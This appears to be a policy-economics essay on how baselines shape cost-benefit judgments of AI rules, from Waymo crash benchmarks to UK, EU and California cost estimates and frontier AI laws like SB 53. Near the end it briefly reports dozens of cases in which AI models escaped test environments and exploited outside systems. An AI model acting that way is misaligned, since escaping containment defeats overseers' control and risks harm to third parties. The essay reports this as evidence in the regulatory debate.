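The average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) writes that a car that only matches this average is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He used a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. They were sober, rested, attentive and cautious for about 19 percent of their driving, but that driving accounted for only 12 percent of the crashes. A driver in this state therefore crashes about 33 percent less than average.

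Nearly all of that difference comes from paying attention. Removing only drunk driving lowered the crash rate by less than 1 percent. But most crashes in the study were minor bumps, and drunk drivers cause a much larger share of deaths, so for serious crashes the sober benchmark would be stricter than Goodall's figure implies.

Newer cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency, also crash less. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 20 percent fewer injury claims than average.

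The table applies these differences to Waymo's benchmark on the untested assumption that they hold for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo drives.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.77 | 82% |
| Average driver in a newer car | 3.02 | 78% |
| Average driver, police-reported crashes only | 2.56 | 74% |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | 2.51 | 73% |
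| The same careful driver in a newer car | 2.01 | 67% |
| Driver with a child in the back seat | 1.26 | 47% |

The fifth row is probably too strict, because automatic braking mostly helps drivers who aren't paying attention. The last row uses Goodall's finding that people driving with a child in the back seat crash at a third of the average rate. Waymo does better than the human driver in every row, though the size of its advantage depends on which driver it is compared with.

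A regulator who wants to know the effect of allowing robotaxis needs another benchmark, the trips the cars replace. Many passengers would otherwise have hired a human driver, and Waymo says there are no public data on such drivers' crash rates across a wide range of outcomes. Other passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. Even if these other trips would have caused no injury crashes, Waymo would still reduce such crashes as long as more than 18 percent of its miles replaced average human driving (0.67 ÷ 3.77).

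How much Waymo's cars could increase total driving before crashes rose depends on how much human driving they replace. If they made only new trips, any increase would add crashes, but if they replaced all human driving, total driving could more than quintuple before crashes rose. Waymo doesn't account for this when it claims that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent before crashes rose.

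### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

Before any of these data existed, Kalra and Groves (2017) at RAND, a policy research institute, tried to forecast how a strict safety requirement would affect road deaths. Their model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, estimates deaths from how safe driverless cars are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much people drive. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

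RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, people can buy cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90 percent safer by 2035, and by 2060 they account for 80 percent of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives, compared with a future without driverless cars. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. Adoption is then faster, reaching 80 percent in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

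Introducing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them. The cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, so each mile they take over reduces the expected number of deaths.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by driving on public roads. Kalra compared them to teenage drivers, who need practice. If developers could improve the cars just as fast with simulations and small test fleets, a strict rule would delay their introduction by less and lead to fewer deaths. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right policy was probably between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a driverless car company and said he had no influence on the work.

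The forecast has proved wrong in some respects. In 2020 nobody could buy a driverless car, and Waymo was only opening its robotaxi service in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have since driven, in total, less than 0.01 percent of the miles Americans drive in a single year. No American rule required the cars to be nearly perfect, so the technology and its cost must explain much of the delay. A strict rule can't cause deaths in years when there are no cars for it to hold back, so the estimate of 520,000 lives lost is too high.

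Waymo's cars were also far more than 10 percent safer than human drivers when they first appeared in large numbers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. After 38 times that distance, the figure is 82 percent. This improvement is much less steep than the one in the model, although Waymo moved into new cities and changed its benchmark in the meantime. Much of the learning seems to have happened before the cars carried the public, so a rule requiring them to be 75 percent safer might have delayed Waymo very little.

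The prediction about a backlash partly came true. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, in part because, it said, the company had withheld video. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later, but Waymo kept operating and expanded.

### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closure. The DMV replied, in effect, that such incursions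 had kept happening despite earlier corrections. The ban will last until Waymo fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The 82 percent figure isn't enough to tell whether the ban is a net gain, because it excludes freeways. Waymo's cars might do just as well there, since freeways have no cross traffic or pedestrians. They might also do worse, because being hit from behind is far more dangerous at freeway speed. Teoh and colleagues found that on streets, Waymos hit other cars from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers do, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

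The ban's effect also depends on who drives instead. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and a Waymo passenger's trip is 10 miles by freeway or 12 miles on ordinary streets. The table shows how many injury crashes the ban would then add per million trips, using Waymo's actual rate on streets.

| Waymo's freeway crash rate | Passengers switch to human drivers | Waymo takes them by ordinary streets |
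|---|---|---|
| 82% below the human rate | 8.2 more | 6.2 more |
| Equal to the human rate | No change | 2.0 fewer |

A count of injury crashes would still not include the danger that worried the DMV, which is that one car entering a construction zone at high speed could kill several people working there on foot. To compare that risk with the figures in the table, regulators would need to know how often Waymos and human drivers enter these zones per million miles, and how likely each is to stop in time.

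The voluntary baseline is uncertain too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted its freeway rides in the state once in 2026. If Waymo would have halted them again after a video of the Highway 280 incident spread online, the ban changed only how long the halt lasts. But Waymo has now also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply. If it stopped because of the order, the effects in those cities count as effects of the ban.

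The effect on public acceptance could outweigh all of this. In the RAND scenarios, 20 years of delay led to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. If a deadly freeway crash would set driverless cars back by a year nationwide, a ban that lowered the chance of such a crash by one percentage point would save 260 lives on average, far more than a few months of freeway rides could save. But Cruise's history suggests that the setback might be confined to one company, and the RAND figure is too high. The ban itself may also reduce public acceptance by giving people the impression that the cars are an imminent hazard.

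A short ban that gets Waymo to recognize construction zones reliably would probably be a net gain, since it would displace few trips. The case for the ban weakens each month it stays in place, if Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as on streets. Waymo plans to publish separate freeway crash rates once it has driven enough freeway miles to compare with human driving, but it adds no driverless freeway miles while its nationwide pause continues.

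## Cost estimates for AI rules and the baselines they assume

For most AI rules other than those on driverless cars, the main figures are economists' cost forecasts, made before any company had complied. These forecasts typically include the cost of staff time and lost sales but not the value of preventing harm, so even a rule that worked perfectly would look like a loss.

### Two designs for British regulation

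In March 2023 the British government published an impact assessment of possible AI rules, along with a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compares a new central regulator enforcing rules close to the EU's draft AI Act with a system in which the existing regulators of finance, medicine and other fields each handle AI in their own sector. The baseline is a Britain that adopts no further AI-specific rules while other countries, starting with the EU, adopt theirs.

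The economists measured the effect mainly as revenue lost by British AI firms over ten years. Most of the loss came from bans, because a banned firm loses all its revenue. They assumed that a central regulator would ban 3.2 percent of AI firms, and that sector regulators would ban half as many because they know their industries better. The estimated loss was smaller under sector regulators largely because of this assumption, as the economists acknowledge.

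They treated the lost revenue as lost value to customers and called it a lower bound, partly because they had left out wider damage to productivity and research. But equating the two assumes that customers can't find a substitute. A company that loses one program for screening job applicants will often buy another, so the true loss could be smaller than the estimate.

The duties fall most heavily on "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams or manages traffic. Under the central design, complying costs a small firm about £34,000 a year for each such product, or £68,000 if it sells two. In the model, the firm passes half of this on to customers and leaves the market if the other half exceeds its profit. At the assumed 10 percent profit margin, a small high-risk firm needs about £340,000 in yearly revenue to survive. The sector design costs firms more in total, because every firm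 must meet some minimum requirements, but it drives out fewer high-risk firms, so less revenue is lost.

To estimate the effect on investment, the economists used the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. An index of policy uncertainty, compiled from newspaper articles, rose by 0.19 points in Britain that month. A Spanish study had found that a one-point rise lowers small firms' investment rate by 4.7 percentage points. The economists multiplied the two figures to get a drop of about 0.9 percentage points, from a rate of between 13 and 16 percent, and applied it for two years in their model. This before-and-after comparison covers two months and attributes the whole rise in uncertainty to the GDPR.

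They put a monetary value on only one benefit, greater public trust. Based on interviews and a study of online shopping, they estimated that it would raise purchases of AI products by about 0.4 percent under the central design and 0.8 percent under the sector design.

### Where £7.5 billion comes from

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) used much of this work but considered different designs. The department preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, give them a legal duty to consider a set of principles, and add some central support. The table shows the assessment's ten-year totals, with future amounts discounted.

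| Design | Costs | Priced benefits | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators, voluntary principles | £203 million | £36 million | £168 million |
| Existing regulators, duty to consider the principles (preferred) | £387 million | £36 million | £351 million |
| Central regulator, rules like the EU draft | £7,567 million | £57 million | £7,510 million |

The large gap between the last two rows depends mostly on businesses that use AI rather than sell it. The department counted 3,269 AI firms and about 432,000 businesses that had adopted AI. It assumed that 40 percent of the adopters would act to comply with a central regulator, and marked that figure "No evidence to support this estimate". In its sensitivity tests, raising the share to 60 percent adds about £3 billion in compliance costs. The 40 percent therefore accounts for about £6 billion, or four fifths of the design's total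 cost. If only 10 percent of adopters acted, as the department assumed for the preferred design, the net cost would fall to about £3 billion.

The department also assumed, again without evidence, that complying with the preferred design would cost each business a tenth as much. When it tested a scenario in which 33 percent of systems counted as high-risk instead of 8 percent, the central regulator's net cost rose to £21.9 billion. The higher share came from a survey of startups, which may have had reason to be pessimistic.

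The baseline also assumes that British firms not selling to the EU would do nothing voluntarily to meet the EU's rules. But Frontier Economics reports that many AI businesses already have procedures that overlap with the proposed duties, and work that firms already do isn't an incremental cost.

Both analyses also used market forecasts made before ChatGPT. Frontier Economics extrapolated the growth in venture investment from 2019 to 2021 out to 2032. By the department's figures, investment in British AI companies was over £2.8 billion in 2021 and £1.3 billion in 2022. The two figures may not cover exactly the same deals, but a three-year boom is a poor basis for a baseline trend.

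### Harm without a price

The priced benefits in the table are extra profits from greater trust. For the first year of the preferred design, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology calculated them as follows:

0.05 (rise in trust) × 40% (share of perceived risk that AI rules affect) × 0.12 (effect on buying) × £11.2 billion (sales) × 10% (profit margin) = £2.7 million

Experts guessed the rise in trust on a five-point scale, and the estimate of its effect on buying comes from the study of online shopping. The calculation also wrongly treats a change of 0.0024 points on a rating scale as a 0.24 percent rise in sales.

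The department left a potentially much larger gain out of its totals. It suggested that clearer rules might raise British spending on AI by £2 billion to £4 billion a year by 2025. If a tenth of the lower figure were profit, that profit would cover the preferred design's ten-year cost in under two years. However, the spending estimate depends on another guess, that better regulation would close 10 to 20 percent of the gap between the government's central and optimistic forecasts.

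Neither analysis estimates the total value of prevented harm. Frontier Economics judged that AI can cause harm in too many, often hidden, ways to estimate how much of it each design would prevent. As an illustration, it cited a study that put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of that and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be about £127 million.

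A design breaks even when the value of the harm it prevents equals its net cost, which averages about £41 million a year for the preferred design and £890 million for the central regulator. If the £127 million is a yearly figure, which the department could not confirm, preventing that much discrimination would be worth about three times the preferred design's cost. The central regulator would have to prevent about seven times as much harm to break even, including harms such as fraud and online abuse. The cost totals alone therefore can't show whether either design is worthwhile.

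Britain has adopted neither the legal duty nor the central regulator. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) describes a new government's plan to regulate developers of the most powerful models instead. The government then postponed its bill by at least a year, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the program for 2026 contained only narrower reforms and no general AI bill. So far, the with-rule scenario has stayed close to the cheapest design in the table.

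### California's hours and the chatbots' hours

California's privacy regulator proposed rules requiring many businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data and to let people opt out of automated decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Economists hired to analyze the rules estimated first-year costs of $207 million for the risk assessments and $835 million for the rules on automated decisions. Much of the package was not about AI, including cybersecurity audits, which alone accounted for another $2 billion.

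In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, Rinehart (2025) criticizes how the economists reached these figures. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law the new rules would cover, so they averaged three cases in which the rules covered 25, 50 and 100 percent of them. Each business would need 120 hours for risk assessments at $56.40 an hour, which gives first-year totals of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. Rinehart argues that the highest case should be the main estimate because all covered businesses will eventually have to comply. But the rules require risk assessments only for certain uses of data, so businesses that don't use data in those ways wouldn't need them.

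His point about wages is stronger. A small business may have to hire a consultant, and cybersecurity consultants charge about $148 an hour.

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would need to comply in the first year. He included a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced AI models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

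| Estimate | Risk assessments | Automated decisions | Federal reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 120 hours | 240–360 hours | 333 hours |
| ChatGPT | 90–250 hours | 80–300 hours | 280 hours |
| Claude and Grok | 400–580 hours | 450–730 hours | 380–1,140 hours |

Rinehart concludes that officials may systematically underestimate compliance costs, though he calls all of the estimates "heroic". The evidence for this is weak, partly because the chatbots learned from much of the same text. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three companies that kept timesheets. The official and chatbot estimates may also assume different baselines. California's economists wrote that they had considered the "regulatory delta", meaning the difference from existing rules. Rinehart asked the chatbots how many hours compliance would take, which could include work that existing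 laws already require.

His ten-year totals also appear to be about ten times too high. He puts the official estimates at $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions. But the official yearly costs he quotes, discounted at his 2 percent rate, total $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion. His figures for full compliance have the same problem.

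For the federal rule, the disagreement over hours hardly matters. The Commerce Department expected 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Even if each company needed the 1,140 hours that Claude estimated, the total would be $1.7 million at a lawyer's wage of about $100 an hour. One executive thought each company might spend up to $815,500 a year, which would still total only about $12 million.

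California narrowed its rules before adopting them. CalMatters, a news site, reported in 2025 that the changes cut the expected first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, mainly because far fewer businesses would have to comply. Estimates based on the earlier draft, including Rinehart's, are therefore for a version that California never adopted.

### The EU's forecast and the savings from delay

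In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI. Verification would add 2 to 5 percent. The Commission assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. Frontier Economics points out that the supporting study used 10 percent without explaining why.

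Later that year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), used the supporting study to claim that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who co-wrote the study, replied that most of the duties covered only high-risk systems, and that the study's extra cost of 17 percent applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already. The two sides used different baselines. The Center counted everything the Act requires as a new cost, while the three co-authors subtracted what careful developers would do anyway.

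ITIF returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. Nagrath (2026) gives no total but argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. American chatbots have over 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones have 0.03 percent. Nagrath concludes that Chinese companies can spend more on innovation because they avoid comparable costs. But they avoid those costs by having almost no European customers, and few American companies would give up their European business to do the same.

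Nagrath also warns of fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, a maximum that applies only to banned uses of AI. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025, that would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it expected from AI. A company that complies pays no fine, so an estimate should not add the largest possible fine to the full cost of compliance.

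In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay was part of a package of changes to digital laws that the Commission claimed would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Because the package also covers data, privacy and cybersecurity laws, that figure can't be compared directly with the Commission's 2021 forecast for the AI Act, whose highest figure was a tenth as large.

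A delay saves money only against a baseline in which the duties would have applied on time. Suppose a system costs €7,000 to bring into compliance and €5,000 a year afterward for human oversight, in line with the 2021 forecast. Delaying the duties by 16 months saves about €6,700 in oversight and, at 5 percent interest, about €500 from spending the €7,000 later. The €7,000 must still be spent eventually, and developers that have already spent it do not get the €500 saving. Against a baseline with no AI Act, the delay saves nothing, because nobody would have had to comply.

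If the savings from the delay are measured against a baseline in which the duties apply from August 2026, any protection people would have had from that date counts as a loss. That baseline is uncertain because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. Without the delay, companies might have spent more by guessing what the standards would require, or regulators might have left the duties largely unenforced.

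### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A rare measured effect comes from Italy. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until April 28. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries, who still had access.

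Their first study, published in 2023, covered more than 8,000 users. Using difference-in-differences, they found that Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Using synthetic controls, they also found sharp increases in searches for ways around the block and in the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

This suggests the ban disrupted work for two days rather than four weeks. A drop of half also seems too large to come only from losing a four-month-old chatbot, so people probably spent some of those hours finding a way around the block. The British model, by contrast, assumes that everyone complies and that banned products disappear. If customers can still reach a banned product, the ban costs less than the model predicts, but it also prevents less harm.

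The result changed when Kreitmeir and Raschky expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users and measured daily output. They then found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban disrupted some people's work, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure for its cost. Neither study estimated the value of the privacy that the ban was meant to protect.

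### How American review treats unpriced benefits

A federal rule on frontier AI could have the same imbalance as the British proposals, with costs estimated in dollars and the main benefit described only in words. American agencies must send major rules and their cost-benefit analyses to the OMB office that reviews regulations. That office can press an agency to weaken a rule, and agencies withdraw about 6 percent of the rules it reviews. An agency that expects objections may also weaken a rule before sending it, which the 6 percent figure wouldn't include.

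The analysis often has little influence. Agencies frequently write it after choosing the rule, and a president who wants a strict rule can override the reviewers. It matters more for narrow technical rules, where the numbers are good enough to show that one threshold is better than another.

Companies can also challenge a rule in court as "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must then generally show that it had reasons for its choices. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a rule on elections to company boards because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. But in 2013 the same court upheld a rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the agency that issued it had not put a number on that benefit. The court held that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". A frontier AI rule would probably survive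 on the same grounds if the agency explained why it could not quantify the benefits. The outcome is less certain since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. That ruling concerned a different question, but it may make judges less deferential in general.

OMB's 2003 circular also allows a break-even analysis. If a rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by 0.2 percentage points. This reduction must be in addition to what developers would have achieved without the rule. As with core melts, nobody could detect such a small change from the accident record, so the analysis shows what officials would have to believe to justify the rule, but not whether that belief is true.

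Estimating a rule's benefits in dollars would not reduce the cost offsets that Executive Order 14192 requires. A rule that costs $200 million and prevents $2 billion of harm needs the same $200 million in offsets as a $200 million rule that prevents none. The order exempts rules that concern national security, so a frontier AI rule might qualify if the agency could justify it on those grounds.

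## Frontier AI safety laws compared with what companies would do anyway

A law on frontier AI prevents harm only if it makes developers more careful than they would have been without it. This is hard to judge for the laws now in force because they mostly require what the largest developers had already promised to do.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. Each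 must also update the framework every year, publish a report on each new model before releasing it, tell the state about serious incidents, and protect employees who report dangers.

Each company decides what goes into its framework, but the law then requires the company to follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered.

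New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the largest models. The table is based on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026.

| Law | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Company discloses whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
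| New York RAISE Act | Company discloses whether it used any | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |

The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and officials can add smaller models that they consider dangerous. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how, and also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation. In May 2026, public estimates put three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more above the EU's. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so the real numbers are probably higher.

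### What companies had already promised

In May 2024, leading AI companies committed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not make acceptable. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Oxford researchers compared several companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice and found a great deal of overlap.

Companies have done less than they promised. CSIS also cites an index that found only three of seven companies reporting substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. SaferAI, which also rates developers, gave the best company's risk management a score of 34 percent. These grades involve judgment, but they suggest that a baseline taken from companies' published frameworks would be too optimistic. EPA's economists faced the same choice with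 their PCB rule, when the old rule as written and as enforced gave different baselines.

SB 53 adds little beyond paperwork if companies would have kept their promises anyway. Otherwise, its effect depends on whether anyone can detect violations. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

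Supporters also see the law as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, says that acting early risks locking in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in letting companies design their own precautions while the state gathers information and checks their claims. The Carnegie report says that California still needs better independent testing and fuller incident reports, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of its writers helped design the approach it judges, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The report does not estimate how much the law has reduced risk.

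### One invented law and several baselines

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. Without safeguards, its chance is 0.10 percent a year. Companies' voluntary safeguards lower that to 0.04 percent, and a law lowers it further to 0.03 percent. Full safeguards cost $2 billion a year, of which companies would spend $1.5 billion anyway.

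Compared with no safeguards, the law prevents $7 billion of expected damage a year for $2 billion, a net gain of $5 billion. Compared with the safeguards companies would adopt voluntarily, it prevents another $1 billion of damage for an extra $0.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. Opponents and supporters can both get the wrong result by taking the benefit from one baseline and the cost from the other. An opponent might subtract the full $2 billion cost from the $1 billion benefit and get a loss of $1 billion, while a supporter might subtract the extra $0.5 billion cost from the $7 billion benefit and get a gain of $6.5 billion.

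Competition might also have weakened the voluntary safeguards. If companies would eventually have spent only $0.4 billion, leaving a yearly chance of 0.08 percent, the same law is worth $3.4 billion a year.

A law could instead drive some developers to countries with weaker rules. If this made the chance under the law 0.045 percent, the law would have a net cost of $1 billion a year compared with stable voluntary safeguards. Relocation affects the scenario with the law but not the baseline, so it can happen alongside a change in the baseline, as in the last row of the table.

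| Yearly chance without the law | Yearly chance with the law | Damage prevented | Extra cost | Net effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (no safeguards) | 0.03% | $7 billion | $2 billion | +$5 billion |
| 0.04% (voluntary safeguards last) | 0.03% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 0.08% (voluntary safeguards erode) | 0.03% | $5 billion | $1.6 billion | +$3.4 billion |
| 0.04% (voluntary safeguards last) | 0.045% (work moves abroad) | −$0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | −$1 billion |
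| 0.08% (voluntary safeguards erode) | 0.045% (work moves abroad) | $3.5 billion | $1.6 billion | +$1.9 billion |

The evidence for picking the right row has to come from how companies behave, because the difference between 0.04 and 0.03 percent is one catastrophe in 10,000 years, which is too small to detect in the accident record.

The invented law also does more than SB 53, which doesn't require full safeguards. SB 53's value may come mainly from the information it produces. If there is a 20 percent chance that voluntary safeguards are eroding, and the companies' reports would reveal this and lead the state to pass the invented law, the reports are worth about $0.7 billion a year (20 percent of $3.4 billion). They are worth much less if companies leave out bad news. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complains that developers' own risk reports consistently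 understate threats.

### Whether voluntary safeguards would last

The best evidence that companies would act safely without a law is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. The model could find large numbers of software vulnerabilities on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do this. An early version of New York's law would have banned the release of models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed that part.

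SB 53 was already in force and required Anthropic to follow its own framework, so the restriction isn't a pure case of voluntary restraint. It is also a single decision by the company with the best grade in one tracker of the Seoul commitments. Nor did it keep such models off the market for long. In June, Anthropic announced that it had launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

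Five large developers have also agreed to let a federal center test their models before release. Like the Seoul commitments, these agreements came while legislators were considering mandatory rules. Some companies may have acted partly to make such rules seem unnecessary, so a baseline without the laws should perhaps also leave out some of the voluntary safeguards.

The case for erosion rests more on incentives than on measurements. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that developers are in an existential race for market share. Safety research costs money up front, and competitors can use many of its findings for free. In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models, but by 2025 the industry was fighting much milder proposals for mandatory outside evaluation. However, a company can oppose a requirement and still take the precaution, so this opposition is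 only weak evidence of erosion.

Recent incidents are more worrying. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. These cases show that existing safeguards, including any that SB 53 added, were inadequate. Companies had not necessarily become less careful, since more capable models can cause more incidents even when precautions stay the same.

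That growth in capabilities makes a fixed baseline especially misleading. The scenario with the rule also changes over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone first demonstrates it. As more people can afford to reproduce it, controls weaken even if the policy stays the same. SB 53 covers only very large training runs by very large companies, so it would miss most of these later copies.

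It seems more likely than not that companies will weaken their safety promises somewhat over time. SB 53 probably slows this, since a company that wants to weaken a promise has to do so publicly. But it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Developers would still face lawsuits without a safety law, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth. In the invented example, the last step, which lowers the risk from 0.04 to 0.03 percent, prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year for $0.5 billion. If one such company were responsible for all the risk, that step would save it at most $0.1 billion in expected liability, so it wouldn't pay for the extra safeguards just to avoid lawsuits. The Californian homeowners who fireproofed their houses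 voluntarily had a stronger incentive because they were protecting their own property.

Trout examines whether insurers could reduce harm from AI without safety laws. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, pay for safety research or refuse coverage. But insurance also makes customers less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's measures prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes.

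Trout thinks this could work for catastrophic AI risks if a few large developers shared one specialized insurer, preferably one they owned jointly, but he doesn't expect that to happen unless the government requires it. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so it has an interest in such a requirement, but his conclusion counts against relying on insurance as a substitute for regulation. An insurance requirement would be another regulation, so insurance that exists only because of it doesn't belong in a voluntary baseline.

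California has tried a milder approach. Moses describes a 2026 law, SB 813, that lets developers volunteer for audits by state-approved organizations and lets courts consider those audits in later lawsuits.

### Other governments' rules

If California had not passed SB 53, the same companies would still face the EU's duties and New York's law. Against that baseline, SB 53 adds very little. New York's law also adds very little if the baseline includes California's. Several overlapping laws can each seem to add little when judged one at a time, even if repealing all of them would make a large difference.

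SB 53 also inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states' bills moved quickly toward the final, less controversial version of SB 53. A baseline that keeps those laws as they are would therefore subtract some of SB 53's effects, much as spillovers did in the studies of California's building and energy codes.

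There is only weak evidence that Congress would have acted if the states had not. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) reports that a presidential order in June 2026 created only a voluntary testing program and ruled out mandatory licensing, after the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. A bipartisan draft bill released the same month would impose duties similar to those in the state laws and block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed an equally strict law two years after California did, California's law would have a net effect only for those two years. In the invented example, that effect would total $1 billion if voluntary safeguards last and $6.8 billion if they erode.

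### An accident and then a harsher law

If a government doesn't pass a mild law now, it may pass a harsh one later. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for proof of harm can leave a government unprepared. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. The researchers want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, as SB 53 is meant to do.

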